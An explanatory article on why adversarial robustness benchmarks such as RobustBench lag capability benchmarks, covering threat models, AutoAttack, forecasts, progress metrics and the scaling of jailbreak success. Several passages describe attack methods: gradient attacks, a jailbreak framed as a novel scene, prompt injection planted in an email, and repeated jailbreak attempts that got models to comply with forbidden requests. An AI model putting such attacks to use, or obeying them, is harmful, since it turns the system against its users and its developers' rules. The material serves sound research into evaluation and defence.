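# Why robustness benchmarks improve more slowly than capability benchmarks

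## What capability and robustness benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. A capability benchmark measures average performance on a fixed set of tasks, such as labelling photographs or repairing software. A robustness benchmark measures how well that performance holds up when someone attacks the system, the data differ from its training data, or the task changes slightly. Capability scores have risen quickly on several prominent measures while robustness scores have risen slowly, and researchers disagree about why.

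The plainest example is CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. A classifier is a program that assigns each image to a class. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the best classifier on record at 99.50% correct. When an attacker may slightly alter the pixels, the best score is 73.71%, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for attack-resistant classifiers. That score belongs to a different model, which gets 93.68% on unaltered images. Its builders gave up some ordinary accuracy for resistance, and it still loses another twenty points under attack. The lowest entry on the leaderboard is an ordinary classifier with no defence, which scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% on attacked ones.

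### An average and a worst case

A capability score is an average over a fixed distribution of inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write it for a classifier as

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(x)=y)$$

which is the probability that the classifier $f$ gives the right label $y$ for an image $x$, when the pair comes at random from the distribution $D$. On unmodified test inputs this is clean accuracy. Tests of agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) mostly work the same way: the usual headline number, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, is the mean rate of task success.

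*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) explains that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average. But random samples are nearly useless for finding rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of distinguishing it from a system that never fails. An attacker, however, searches for the failure instead of sampling at random.

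Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within set limits. The standard formula behind it comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

As before, $x$ is an image and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image, chosen from the set $S$ of permitted changes. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets more wrong, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The inner maximum represents the attack, in which the attacker picks the permitted change that makes the loss largest for a given image and model. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages this largest loss over images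 from $D$. The outer minimum represents the defence, in which the developer looks for parameters that keep the average as small as possible. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

On CIFAR-10, $S$ usually contains every change that shifts each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness value from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift each value by up to 8 steps. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and the attacker may use it on all 3,072 values of an image at once.

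The formula takes the worst case within each image but still averages over images. A robust accuracy of 74% therefore means that, for all but 26% of the test images, nobody has found a permitted change that makes the model misclassify the image.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the leaderboard, defines robust accuracy as the fraction of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every change in $S$. Computing this exactly is infeasible for networks of any useful size, so researchers run attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound, because an attack can miss a change that would cause an error. A better attack can therefore lower the score of a model that has not changed. Clean accuracy doesn't have this problem, because anyone who runs the same model on the same images gets the same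 number.

Certified robustness methods prove mathematically that no permitted change to an input can alter the output. They give a lower bound on robustness, often a very loose one, while attacks give an upper bound. The two bounds almost meet for one small network on the leaderboard, with 32.24% of images proven safe and 32.64% surviving attack, but its clean accuracy is 44.73%.

Developers can also use the formula to build defences. In adversarial training, they attack the training images during training and teach the model to label the attacked versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues used an attack called projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and moves them back within the budget whenever they exceed it. The model that currently leads on CIFAR-10, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*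 (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), was adversarially trained on 300 million synthetic images.

### Three things called robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich observed in 2019 that resistance to attackers was such a popular topic that researchers often used "robustness" to mean only that. The word has two other common meanings, and these kinds of robustness behave differently.

One is accuracy under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a test of this kind, ImageNet-C, by degrading photographs from the large ImageNet collection with 15 types of corruption, among them blur, snow, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. Their formula for the score is

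$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(c(x))=y)\right]$$

where $c$ is a corruption that comes at random from a set $C$. There is no maximum or minimum anywhere in it. Nobody picks the corruption that this particular model handles worst, and a classifier that fails badly in fog can make up the loss on the other 14 types. (Researchers also track effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict.)

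Real-world shifts are messier than added blur. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of stop signs. A self-driving car may encounter one that is tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer who wants the car to ignore it.

The remaining meaning of robustness is consistency over repeated runs. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent may complete a task once and fail it the next time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents with simulated customers. It introduced a consistency measure called pass^k, the chance that all $k$ independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks.

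Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both have a mean success rate of 50%. On pass^8, which counts a task as solved only if all eight attempts succeed, the first agent still scores 50% and the second scores 0.4%. A user could work with the first agent after learning which tasks not to give it.

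Reliability, the wider property, also covers small changes to the task, such as a customer writing "end my plan" instead of the test script's "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues classify such rewordings under "robustness" and exclude attacks from their study, which shows how much the word's meaning can vary between papers.

Of the three robustness measures, only resistance to an attacker is a worst-case measure. Accuracy under shift is an average over corruptions, and consistency over runs is an average over the model's own randomness, although pass^k becomes a strict one as $k$ grows. The difficulty of worst cases can therefore explain slow progress against attackers but not, by itself, slow progress on the two averages.

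### What the attacker may do

A robustness score means little without its threat model, which states the limits on an attacker's knowledge, resources and changes to the input. Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. On the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the attacker tries to cause any wrong label, can inspect the whole model, and can change the image only within the 8/255 budget.

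Robust accuracy varies with the limit on the attack. Bunzel lists 98 defended models under that budget, which caps the change to each value, and their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%. The mean is 76.36% for 20 models under a different budget, which caps the overall size of the change. The two groups contain different models, so the comparison is rough, but either figure needs its budget stated alongside it.

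Some threat models don't limit attackers to small changes. For example, an attacker can rewrite an entire malicious program to evade a detector, as long as the program still does its damage.

Attackers of language models usually want forbidden behaviour, not a wrong label. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer forbids. For instance, a model might refuse to write a fraudulent letter but then write it when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel. According to *StepGuard* (2026), the AgentHarm benchmark gives an agent openly malicious multi-step tasks, such as fraud and harassment, and scores whether the agent refuses them or carries them out.

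In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, to turn the model against its user. For example, an agent sorting a person's email might read a message with a planted order to forward the rest to a stranger. *AgentDojo* (2024) tests for this with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. It has no counterpart to the 8/255 budget, but it describes limits on the length or format of an injection as a possible extension.

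The usual score in these tests is the attack success rate, which can be calculated per attempt or per request. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests, and exactly one attempt succeeds for each request, the rate is 10% of attempts but 100% of requests.

How the tester chooses the attacks matters at least as much. A static test reuses a fixed list of attacks, such as jailbreak prompts that worked on last year's models. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without adaptive attacks to be of "very limited utility", because existing attacks were developed against existing defences and may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength.

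Croce and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 defence whose inventors reported 52.4% robust accuracy. A standard set of attacks reduced that accuracy to 18.50%, and a simple adaptation of one of those attacks to the defence reduced it to 7.40%.

Capability benchmarks have a different weakness: they saturate, meaning that scores get so close to the ceiling that the test no longer separates good systems. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 saturated years ago. The best score was already 99.37% in 2019, and the current record of 99.50% represents 13 more correct images in a test set of 10,000.

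### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The standard set of attacks in that case was AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. At the time, most papers tested their defences with projected gradient descent alone, and the result depended heavily on settings that each team chose for itself. The attack could also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient, which the attack uses to decide how to change each pixel, can round to zero, and the attack stalls. The model then looks robust, even though a change well within the budget may produce a wrong answer.

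AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a new loss function that avoids vanishing gradients. The third searches for the smallest change to an image that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and works only by querying the model. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

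Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They presented it as "the minimal test for any new defense". AutoAttack computes new changes to the images for each model, which makes it much stronger than a saved set of altered images, but it uses the same four methods against every defence.

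RobustBench tests every submitted model with AutoAttack. Its maintainers rerun the evaluation, and entrants must publish a paper and share the model. They exclude three kinds of defence that tend to confuse standard attacks without stopping a determined attacker: models with zero gradients, models that make random choices, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. These exclusions keep the scores trustworthy, but they mean the benchmark doesn't cover some ideas for defences.

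The software also raises a warning when Square Attack, which has the least access to the model, finds noticeably more failures than the attacks with full access, since this suggests the gradients are misleading. A separate column records the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved, and it determines first place on CIFAR-10. One entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to that model, which puts it behind the model from Bartoldson and colleagues, at 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the Bartoldson model first.

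*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the 8/255 limit is unrealistically generous to the attacker, because even simple detectors can spot images with changes of that size. Carlini and colleagues agree that such budgets match real threats poorly, but they think a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

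Researchers have three main explanations for the lag in robustness scores. First, worst-case performance may be inherently harder, since a model must be right under every permitted change. Mądry and colleagues found that this takes much larger networks than ordinary accuracy does. Second, the benchmarks may create the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original labels, and even people score only around 90% on the attacked images. Third, robustness may have received too little effort and compute. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers have reasons to make systems partly robust but few reasons to prepare them for rare events outside past experience.

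## How fast the scores have risen

All three explanations assume that robustness scores have lagged. The best-known evidence is a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned in August 2021. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

### The 2021 forecasting contest

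Three of the four benchmarks measured capability. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had created, consists of competition mathematics problems. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams, from high-school to professional level, and Something Something v2 tests video recognition. The fourth measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. They gave probability distributions, and the table shows their central estimates for the first deadline.

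| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score, June 2022 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. The other two results were towards the edge of what the forecasters expected, but not extremely so. Steinhardt found the pattern somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly.

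One robustness benchmark falling 3.8 points short of its forecast in a single year is limited evidence. The MATH result also depended on chance timing. Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, MATH would have fallen short of its forecast too.

The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record that worked without that limit. The MATH score of 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026, so it does seem to have been surprisingly high.

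MATH scores stayed ahead of the contest's forecasts in later years. The central forecasts were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Minerva had nearly reached the 2025 figure three years early, and a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics reached 69.6% by June 2023. By 2025 the best score on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the test, was at least 97.3%. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, by contrast, passed its 2022 forecast of 70.4% in 2023, about a year late.

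However, a score can rise quickly and still fall short of a forecast. Epoch AI analysed a later survey in which 421 people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025, including scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can resolve 500 real problems in Python software projects. The median forecast for that benchmark was 88%. The best score reached only 80.9%, but it had risen 26 points from 55.0% when the survey began about a year earlier.

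The CIFAR-10 record did not rise in the contest's first year, although the forecasters had expected a gain of several points by June 2022. RobustBench dates the paper behind the 66.56% model to March 2021, five months before the contest began.

A prediction of no change would therefore have been exactly right. Such predictions do well surprisingly often. In a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record), individual participants failed to beat the rule of always predicting no change, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Many of the questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

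AI capability was an exception. The tournament's domain experts had given the MATH outcome a 21.4% probability and the MMLU outcome 25%, while the superforecasters had given them 9.3% and 7.2%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which both groups had considered even less likely. The experts had given it an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

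Forecasters underestimated progress on capability benchmarks in two contests. In the 2025 survey, however, the median forecasts were close on most of the five benchmarks, all of which measured capability. The claim that robustness falls short of forecasts is still based on Steinhardt's one question.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2018

The leaderboard covers a longer period than the contest. The table below shows the best robust accuracy at the end of each year for the 8/255 budget. Each model's score is the lowest that any attack has produced. The table also counts the models on the leaderboard by the publication year RobustBench lists.

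| Year | Models on the leaderboard from that year | Best robust accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 18 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 25 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 23 | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 17 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 4 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 10 | 73.71% |
| 2025 | 0 | 73.71% |

The maintainers run AutoAttack on every model, including those from before 2020, so the early scores are comparable with the later ones. A history built from the scores in the original papers would look quite different. Four models from 2019 and 2020 retain less than 2% accuracy under attack, although they were published as defences.

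The 2018 entry is the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. Most of the later records came with more training data. The 2019 model was trained on extra unlabelled images, the 2023 model on 50 million synthetic images, and the 2024 model on 300 million. Networks also grew, but their size doesn't explain the whole gain. The best robust accuracy for WideResNet-28-10, the network design used for the 2019 record, rose from 59.53% in 2019 to 62.76% in 2020, 67.31% in 2023 and 67.73% in 2024. That is a gain of 8.2 points without a larger network, compared with 14.2 points for the overall record.

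The series ends in a flat line. When Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest model still dated from 2024. (The survey gives the top score as 75.28%, the AutoAttack result that an adapted attack lowered.)

The leaderboard has had no new entries since 2024, so its flat line doesn't prove that the problem is hard. Researchers may have published better defences without submitting them, though *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still put the 73.71% model first in 2026.

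The years 2021 and 2022 are better evidence that raising the record is difficult. Researchers produced 40 of the leaderboard's models in those two years but raised the record by only 0.69 percentage points, or 69 images out of 10,000. None of the 17 models from 2022 beat the record from 2020. The number of models then fell sharply, but the record rose by more than seven points in two years. Progress seems to have depended on a few teams that used far more synthetic data, and much less on how many teams were trying.

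Some researchers may have moved to language models, which would fit the timing: the number of new models dropped from 17 to 4 in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the leaderboard doesn't record what its former entrants did next. Some may have turned to other image tests, or concluded that further gains on this one weren't worth the effort. The counts do show that interest in the leaderboard fell well before the record stopped rising. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose model holds the record, described the problem in 2024 as "simple, long-studied, yet still unsolved".

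Bunzel finds that progress has been much slower on CIFAR-100, a closely related but harder test with 100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten. The best defended model there scores 44.78% under AutoAttack with the same budget. It uses the same technique as the 75.28% model, so an adapted attack might lower its score too.

### How quickly capability tests saturate

Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stopped being a useful measure of progress before most of this robustness work began. A standard WideResNet-28-10 already scored 96.0% in 2016, and the record reached its present 99.50% in 2020.

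Models nearly solved the MATH benchmark in about four years. When Steinhardt's group released it, the best score was 6.9%, and at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what models could do.

These scores depend on the rules of the test, much as a robustness score depends on the threat model. The contest did not allow calculators, because a program can solve many competition problems without any mathematical insight by trying a thousand possible answers. In August 2023, two months after the 69.6% result, GPT-4 scored 84.3% with a tool for running code. That score didn't count under the contest's rules, although it might well have mattered more to someone who just wanted answers to mathematics problems.

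MMLU scores rose more steadily. The record was 67.5% in June 2022, and GPT-4 held the record in June 2023 without any training aimed at the test. Steinhardt attributed the gain mainly to larger models and more training data. General improvements like these raise scores on many capability tests at once, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has not benefited in this way. Its records have come from models trained specifically for robustness.

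Agents improved even faster during 2025. OSWorld tests agents on 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in about a year. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, the best score rose from 35% to 82%. The median forecast for Cybench had been 62%, partly because some forecasters thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking.

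Scores on SWE-bench Verified were approaching a ceiling by the end of 2025. They had reached 80.9%, but between 5% and 10% of the problems are probably faulty. Epoch AI had run many models on the benchmark by then, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of them. The realistic room for improvement was therefore much smaller than the remaining 19 percentage points.

Comparisons between these tests and the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are biased toward showing faster progress in capability. When a capability test saturates, researchers replace it with a harder one, which usually has low initial scores and plenty of room for improvement. FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, began the 2025 survey at 2.0%. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 never saturated, so researchers kept using it. A comparison is therefore likely to cover the capability tests' fastest years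 and a later, slower period for the robustness test.

### Three units of progress

Is a rise from 7% to 50% bigger than a rise from 99% to 99.9%? The first is far larger in percentage points, but the second removes nine-tenths of the errors. Suppose a score goes from $p$ to $q$, both written as fractions between 0 and 1. There are three common ways to measure the gain:

$$\text{percentage points} = 100\,(q-p)$$

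$$\text{share of error removed} = \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{gain in log-odds} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A gain in percentage points shows how many more tasks a system gets right. By this measure, progress seems to stall as scores near the maximum, because few points are left to gain.

The share of error removed measures how much of the original failure rate has gone away. It suits somebody who pays for each failure, such as a company that must refund every botched order. On MATH, the rise from 6.9% to 50.3% cut the error from 93.1% to 49.7%, which removed 47% of it. Early progress on a hard test looks small by this measure. A system that goes from 1% to 10% succeeds ten times as often but removes only 9% of its error.

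The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises the score to 73%, adding 2 raises it to 88%, and adding 3 raises it to 95%. The unit is useful because benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. If the curve is logistic, it becomes a straight line in log-odds, so steady underlying improvement produces equal gains each year. Log-odds are less reliable near 0% and 100%, where a few test questions can change the result a lot. For example, a rise from 2% to 4% adds about as much to the log-odds as a rise from 50% to 67%.

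The table applies all three units to the scores above. It gives two starting points for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath because OpenAI's o3 model raised both scores sharply around the time the 2025 survey opened.

| Benchmark and period | Scores | Points gained | Error removed | Log-odds gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, August 2021 to June 2022 | 6.9% to 50.3% | 43.4 | 47% | 2.61 |
| MATH, June 2022 to June 2023 | 50.3% to 69.6% | 19.3 | 39% | 0.82 |
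| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% to 72.6% | 48.1 | 64% | 2.10 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% to 82% | 47.0 | 72% | 2.14 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025, before o3 | 55.0% to 80.9% | 25.9 | 58% | 1.24 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025, after o3 | 71.7% to 80.9% | 9.2 | 33% | 0.51 |
| FrontierMath, 2025, before o3 | 2.0% to 40.7% | 38.7 | 39% | 3.52 |
| FrontierMath, 2025, after o3 | 24% to 40.7% | 16.7 | 22% | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack, 2018 to 2019 | 44.04% to 59.53% | 15.5 | 28% | 0.63 |
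| CIFAR-10 under attack, 2022 to 2024 | 66.56% to 73.71% | 7.2 | 21% | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack, 2018 to 2024 | 44.04% to 73.71% | 29.7 | 53% | 1.27 |

The last two formulas are meaningless for RE-Bench because its scores can exceed 1. The benchmark gives AI systems open-ended machine-learning problems and sets the performance of human experts at 1. The best AI score rose from 0.61 to 1.13 during 2025.

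Some rankings depend on the unit. FrontierMath had the largest gain in the table in log-odds, but the share of error removed was far larger on OSWorld. The largest one-year gain in robust accuracy, from 2018 to 2019, was bigger than the later SWE-bench Verified gain in points and log-odds, but smaller in share of error removed. Compared with the later FrontierMath gain, it was smaller in points and log-odds but bigger in share of error removed.

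CIFAR-10 is the most awkward case because the comparison depends on the unit. Ordinary accuracy rose 3.5 percentage points between 2016 and 2020, from 96.0% to 99.50%, while robust accuracy rose 29.7 points between 2018 and 2024, more than eight times as much. But percentage points are a poor unit here, since ordinary accuracy had only four points left to gain. Ordinary classifiers removed 88% of their remaining error in four years, while robust ones removed 53% in six. Ordinary classifiers also gained more in log-odds, 2.12 against 1.27.

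Other conclusions hold under any of these choices. From 2022 to 2024, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 3.6 points a year, which removed about 11% of the remaining error each year and added about 0.17 a year in log-odds. Every capability gain in the table took about a year, and the smallest in each column is roughly twice the robustness figure or more. Robustness gains also slowed on all three measures. Robust accuracy rose 22.5 points between 2018 and 2021 but only 7.2 between 2021 and 2024, and the share of error removed fell from 40% to 21%.

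The result depends somewhat on the attack and the assumed maximum score. If the 75.28% model had kept its AutoAttack score, the error removed between 2022 and 2024 would be 26% instead of 21%. If the real maximum is people's accuracy on attacked images, around 90%, the improvement removed about 31% of the removable error. Removing 31% over two years is still slower than any capability gain in the table.

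Another way to compare benchmarks is to measure how long each took to rise through the same range of scores. This avoids choosing a unit, because any rescaling that preserves the order of scores leaves those times unchanged. It also removes part of the bias towards new tests, because every benchmark has to cover the same range.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.04% in 2018 and first passed 72% in 2024. Scores on OSWorld rose through the same range in about a year. Scores on MATH rose from 50.3% to 69.6% in a year, while robust accuracy took about four years to rise from 59.53% to just over 70%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55.0% to 80.9% in about a year, and robust accuracy has never reached 80.9%.

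The speeds therefore differ by a factor of roughly four to six for this benchmark, over the ranges that can be compared. But a score of 70% means different things on the two tests. An OSWorld agent scores 70% by completing that share of ordinary tasks, which nobody has altered to make it fail, while a classifier scores 70% by labeling that share of images correctly under every change the attackers tried.

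## The case that robustness is inherently harder

Some researchers think robustness scores have risen more slowly because worst-case performance is inherently harder to improve. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, set out this view in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023).

### Gleave's forecast

Gleave argued that worst-case robustness may keep lagging behind average-case capability, so that even transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) would probably be open to attack. Many safety researchers had assumed that more capable systems would naturally become robust. But as far as Gleave knew, no machine-learning system that solved a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Image classifiers were still vulnerable after nearly a decade of intense research, and Gleave's own team had trained an opponent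 that beat a superhuman Go program. Ordinary software has flaws too, but its security has improved so much that most attackers can no longer find a way to take over a major operating system remotely.

Gleave gave a 20% chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never do. "Solved" here means only that attackers can't, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. The problem would still count as solved if attackers could always trick a system into giving them 10% more in a trade. The percentages are personal judgements, and they aren't forecasts of benchmark scores.

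Gleave therefore thought an eventual solution more likely than not. Once much of the world economy depends on vulnerable AI systems, companies and governments will have strong reasons to pay for better defences, and AI may do some of the research. Cryptography is a precedent. For decades codebreakers kept pace with code designers, and the Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999. But its successor, adopted in 2001, still appears secure in practice.

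The pessimistic case is that progress in AI improves attacks as well as defences, so the balance between them may never shift. Human-level intelligence doesn't seem to be enough to make a system robust, since cults have manipulated people into giving up their possessions and even their lives.

### One failure is enough

A short calculation shows why a lag is plausible. Suppose an attacker can try $m$ inputs, and each one makes the system fail with probability $q$, independently of the others. The system survives one attempt with probability $1-q$ and all of them with probability $(1-q)^m$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

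$$1-(1-q)^m$$

With $q = 0.001$ and $m = 1{,}000$, the attacker has a 63% chance of success. Halving $q$ would be impressive on an ordinary benchmark, because it removes half the errors, but it would only lower the attacker's chance to 39%. To lower that chance to 1%, the developer must reduce $q$ to about 0.00001, a hundredfold improvement.

| Failure rate per input | Average score | Chance of surviving 1,000 attempts |
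|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 99.95% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 99% |

The average scores differ by less than one percentage point, but the chance of surviving rises from almost zero to near certainty. When $q$ is small, that chance depends almost entirely on the product of $m$ and $q$. A developer who makes failures ten times rarer gains nothing if attackers can now make ten times as many attempts, so cheaper computing doesn't automatically favour the defender.

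However, the formula predicts a delay followed by rapid progress. If $q$ fell tenfold every two years, the chance of surviving would stay near zero for a long time and then climb to 90% within about four years. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has done the opposite, rising quickly at first and then slowing. One possible reason is that the failure rate varies a lot between inputs.

### Are the attempts independent?

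*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) checked the formula against real jailbreaks. It used an earlier team's records of repeated attempts to get models including Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini to comply with 159 forbidden requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The formula held for each request taken separately, with the chance that the model had resisted every attempt falling exponentially with the number of attempts.

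The average over all the requests behaved differently. If $A_m$ is the average success rate after $m$ attempts per request, then for most of the models it followed

$$-\log A_m \approx a\,m^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model. This is a power law, which rises towards 100% much more slowly than the original formula. The cause is a small group of requests with extremely low values of $q$, which hold out long after the others have fallen. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, had no such group. Attackers broke it on every request within their budget, and its average rose faster than a power law.

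For example, suppose 100 requests have an average $q$ of 0.001. If they all have the same $q$, 1,000 attempts at each will break about 63 of them. If ten have a $q$ of 0.01 and the other ninety are unbreakable, the average is still 0.001, but the same number of attempts will break only ten.

Variation has the opposite effect when the attacker needs only one success anywhere. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the chance of at least one failure among $n$ different queries as

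$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)$$

where $q_i$ is the failure probability of query $i$. For a given average, this chance is lowest when all the queries are equally risky. If one query in 1,000 always produces a failure and the rest never do, the average is again 0.001, but failure is certain instead of 63% likely.

Developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may answer billions a day. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from a few of the worst queries, and that the worst query in a sample gets predictably worse as the sample grows. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

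Attackers who learn from their failures break the independence assumption. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that the formula need not hold for adaptive attacks. If each failed attempt improves the next, the formula underestimates the danger. An attacker with full access to an image classifier can follow the gradient instead of guessing. But a company can limit $m$ by suspending an account after a few suspicious requests.

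Repeated attempts also magnify grading mistakes. Suppose the grading program wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successful, and its errors are independent. After 90 attempts per request, it will have recorded at least one success for about 60% of requests, even if the model never failed. Some of the apparent weakness in tests with many attempts may therefore come from grading errors.

The percentages therefore shouldn't be taken literally, but a developer still has to remove failures that are much too rare to affect an average.

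### Robust learning can need far more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that removing rare failures can require far more training examples than achieving ordinary accuracy.

The main setting is a simple problem with two classes, in which each example is a list of $d$ numbers. Examples of one class scatter randomly around a hidden list of averages, and examples of the other scatter around the same list with the signs reversed. Each average is around 1 in size, but the scatter is larger, up to about $d^{1/4}$, so any single number is only weak evidence of the class.

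One labelled example is nevertheless enough for 99% accuracy. The classifier multiplies each number in a new example by the matching number in the labelled one and adds up the results. A large positive total means the two examples probably belong to the same class. Each number contributes only a weak signal, but over thousands of numbers the signals add up while most of the noise cancels out.

An attacker who may shift every number by up to $\varepsilon$ can make small changes add up too. The real signal contributes about $d$ to the total. By shifting every number against the template, the attacker subtracts about $\varepsilon d$ times the typical size of a template entry. With one training example, that size is about $d^{1/4}$, nearly all of it noise, so the attacker wins easily when $d$ is large. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise to about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. The signal then outweighs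 the attack once

$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

ignoring constant factors. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough. They also proved that with substantially fewer, no learning method of any kind does much better than a coin toss under attack. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, an image with four times as many pixels would need about twice as many examples.

How much extra data robust learning needs depends on the type of input. If every input value is either +1 or −1, a classifier can first round away the attacker's small changes, and robust learning then needs no more data than ordinary learning. This may be why researchers made early progress on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly pure black or white.

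When Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, it learned to correctly classify essentially all of the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images. The network had enough capacity to fit the attacks it trained on, but much of what it learned didn't carry over to new images.

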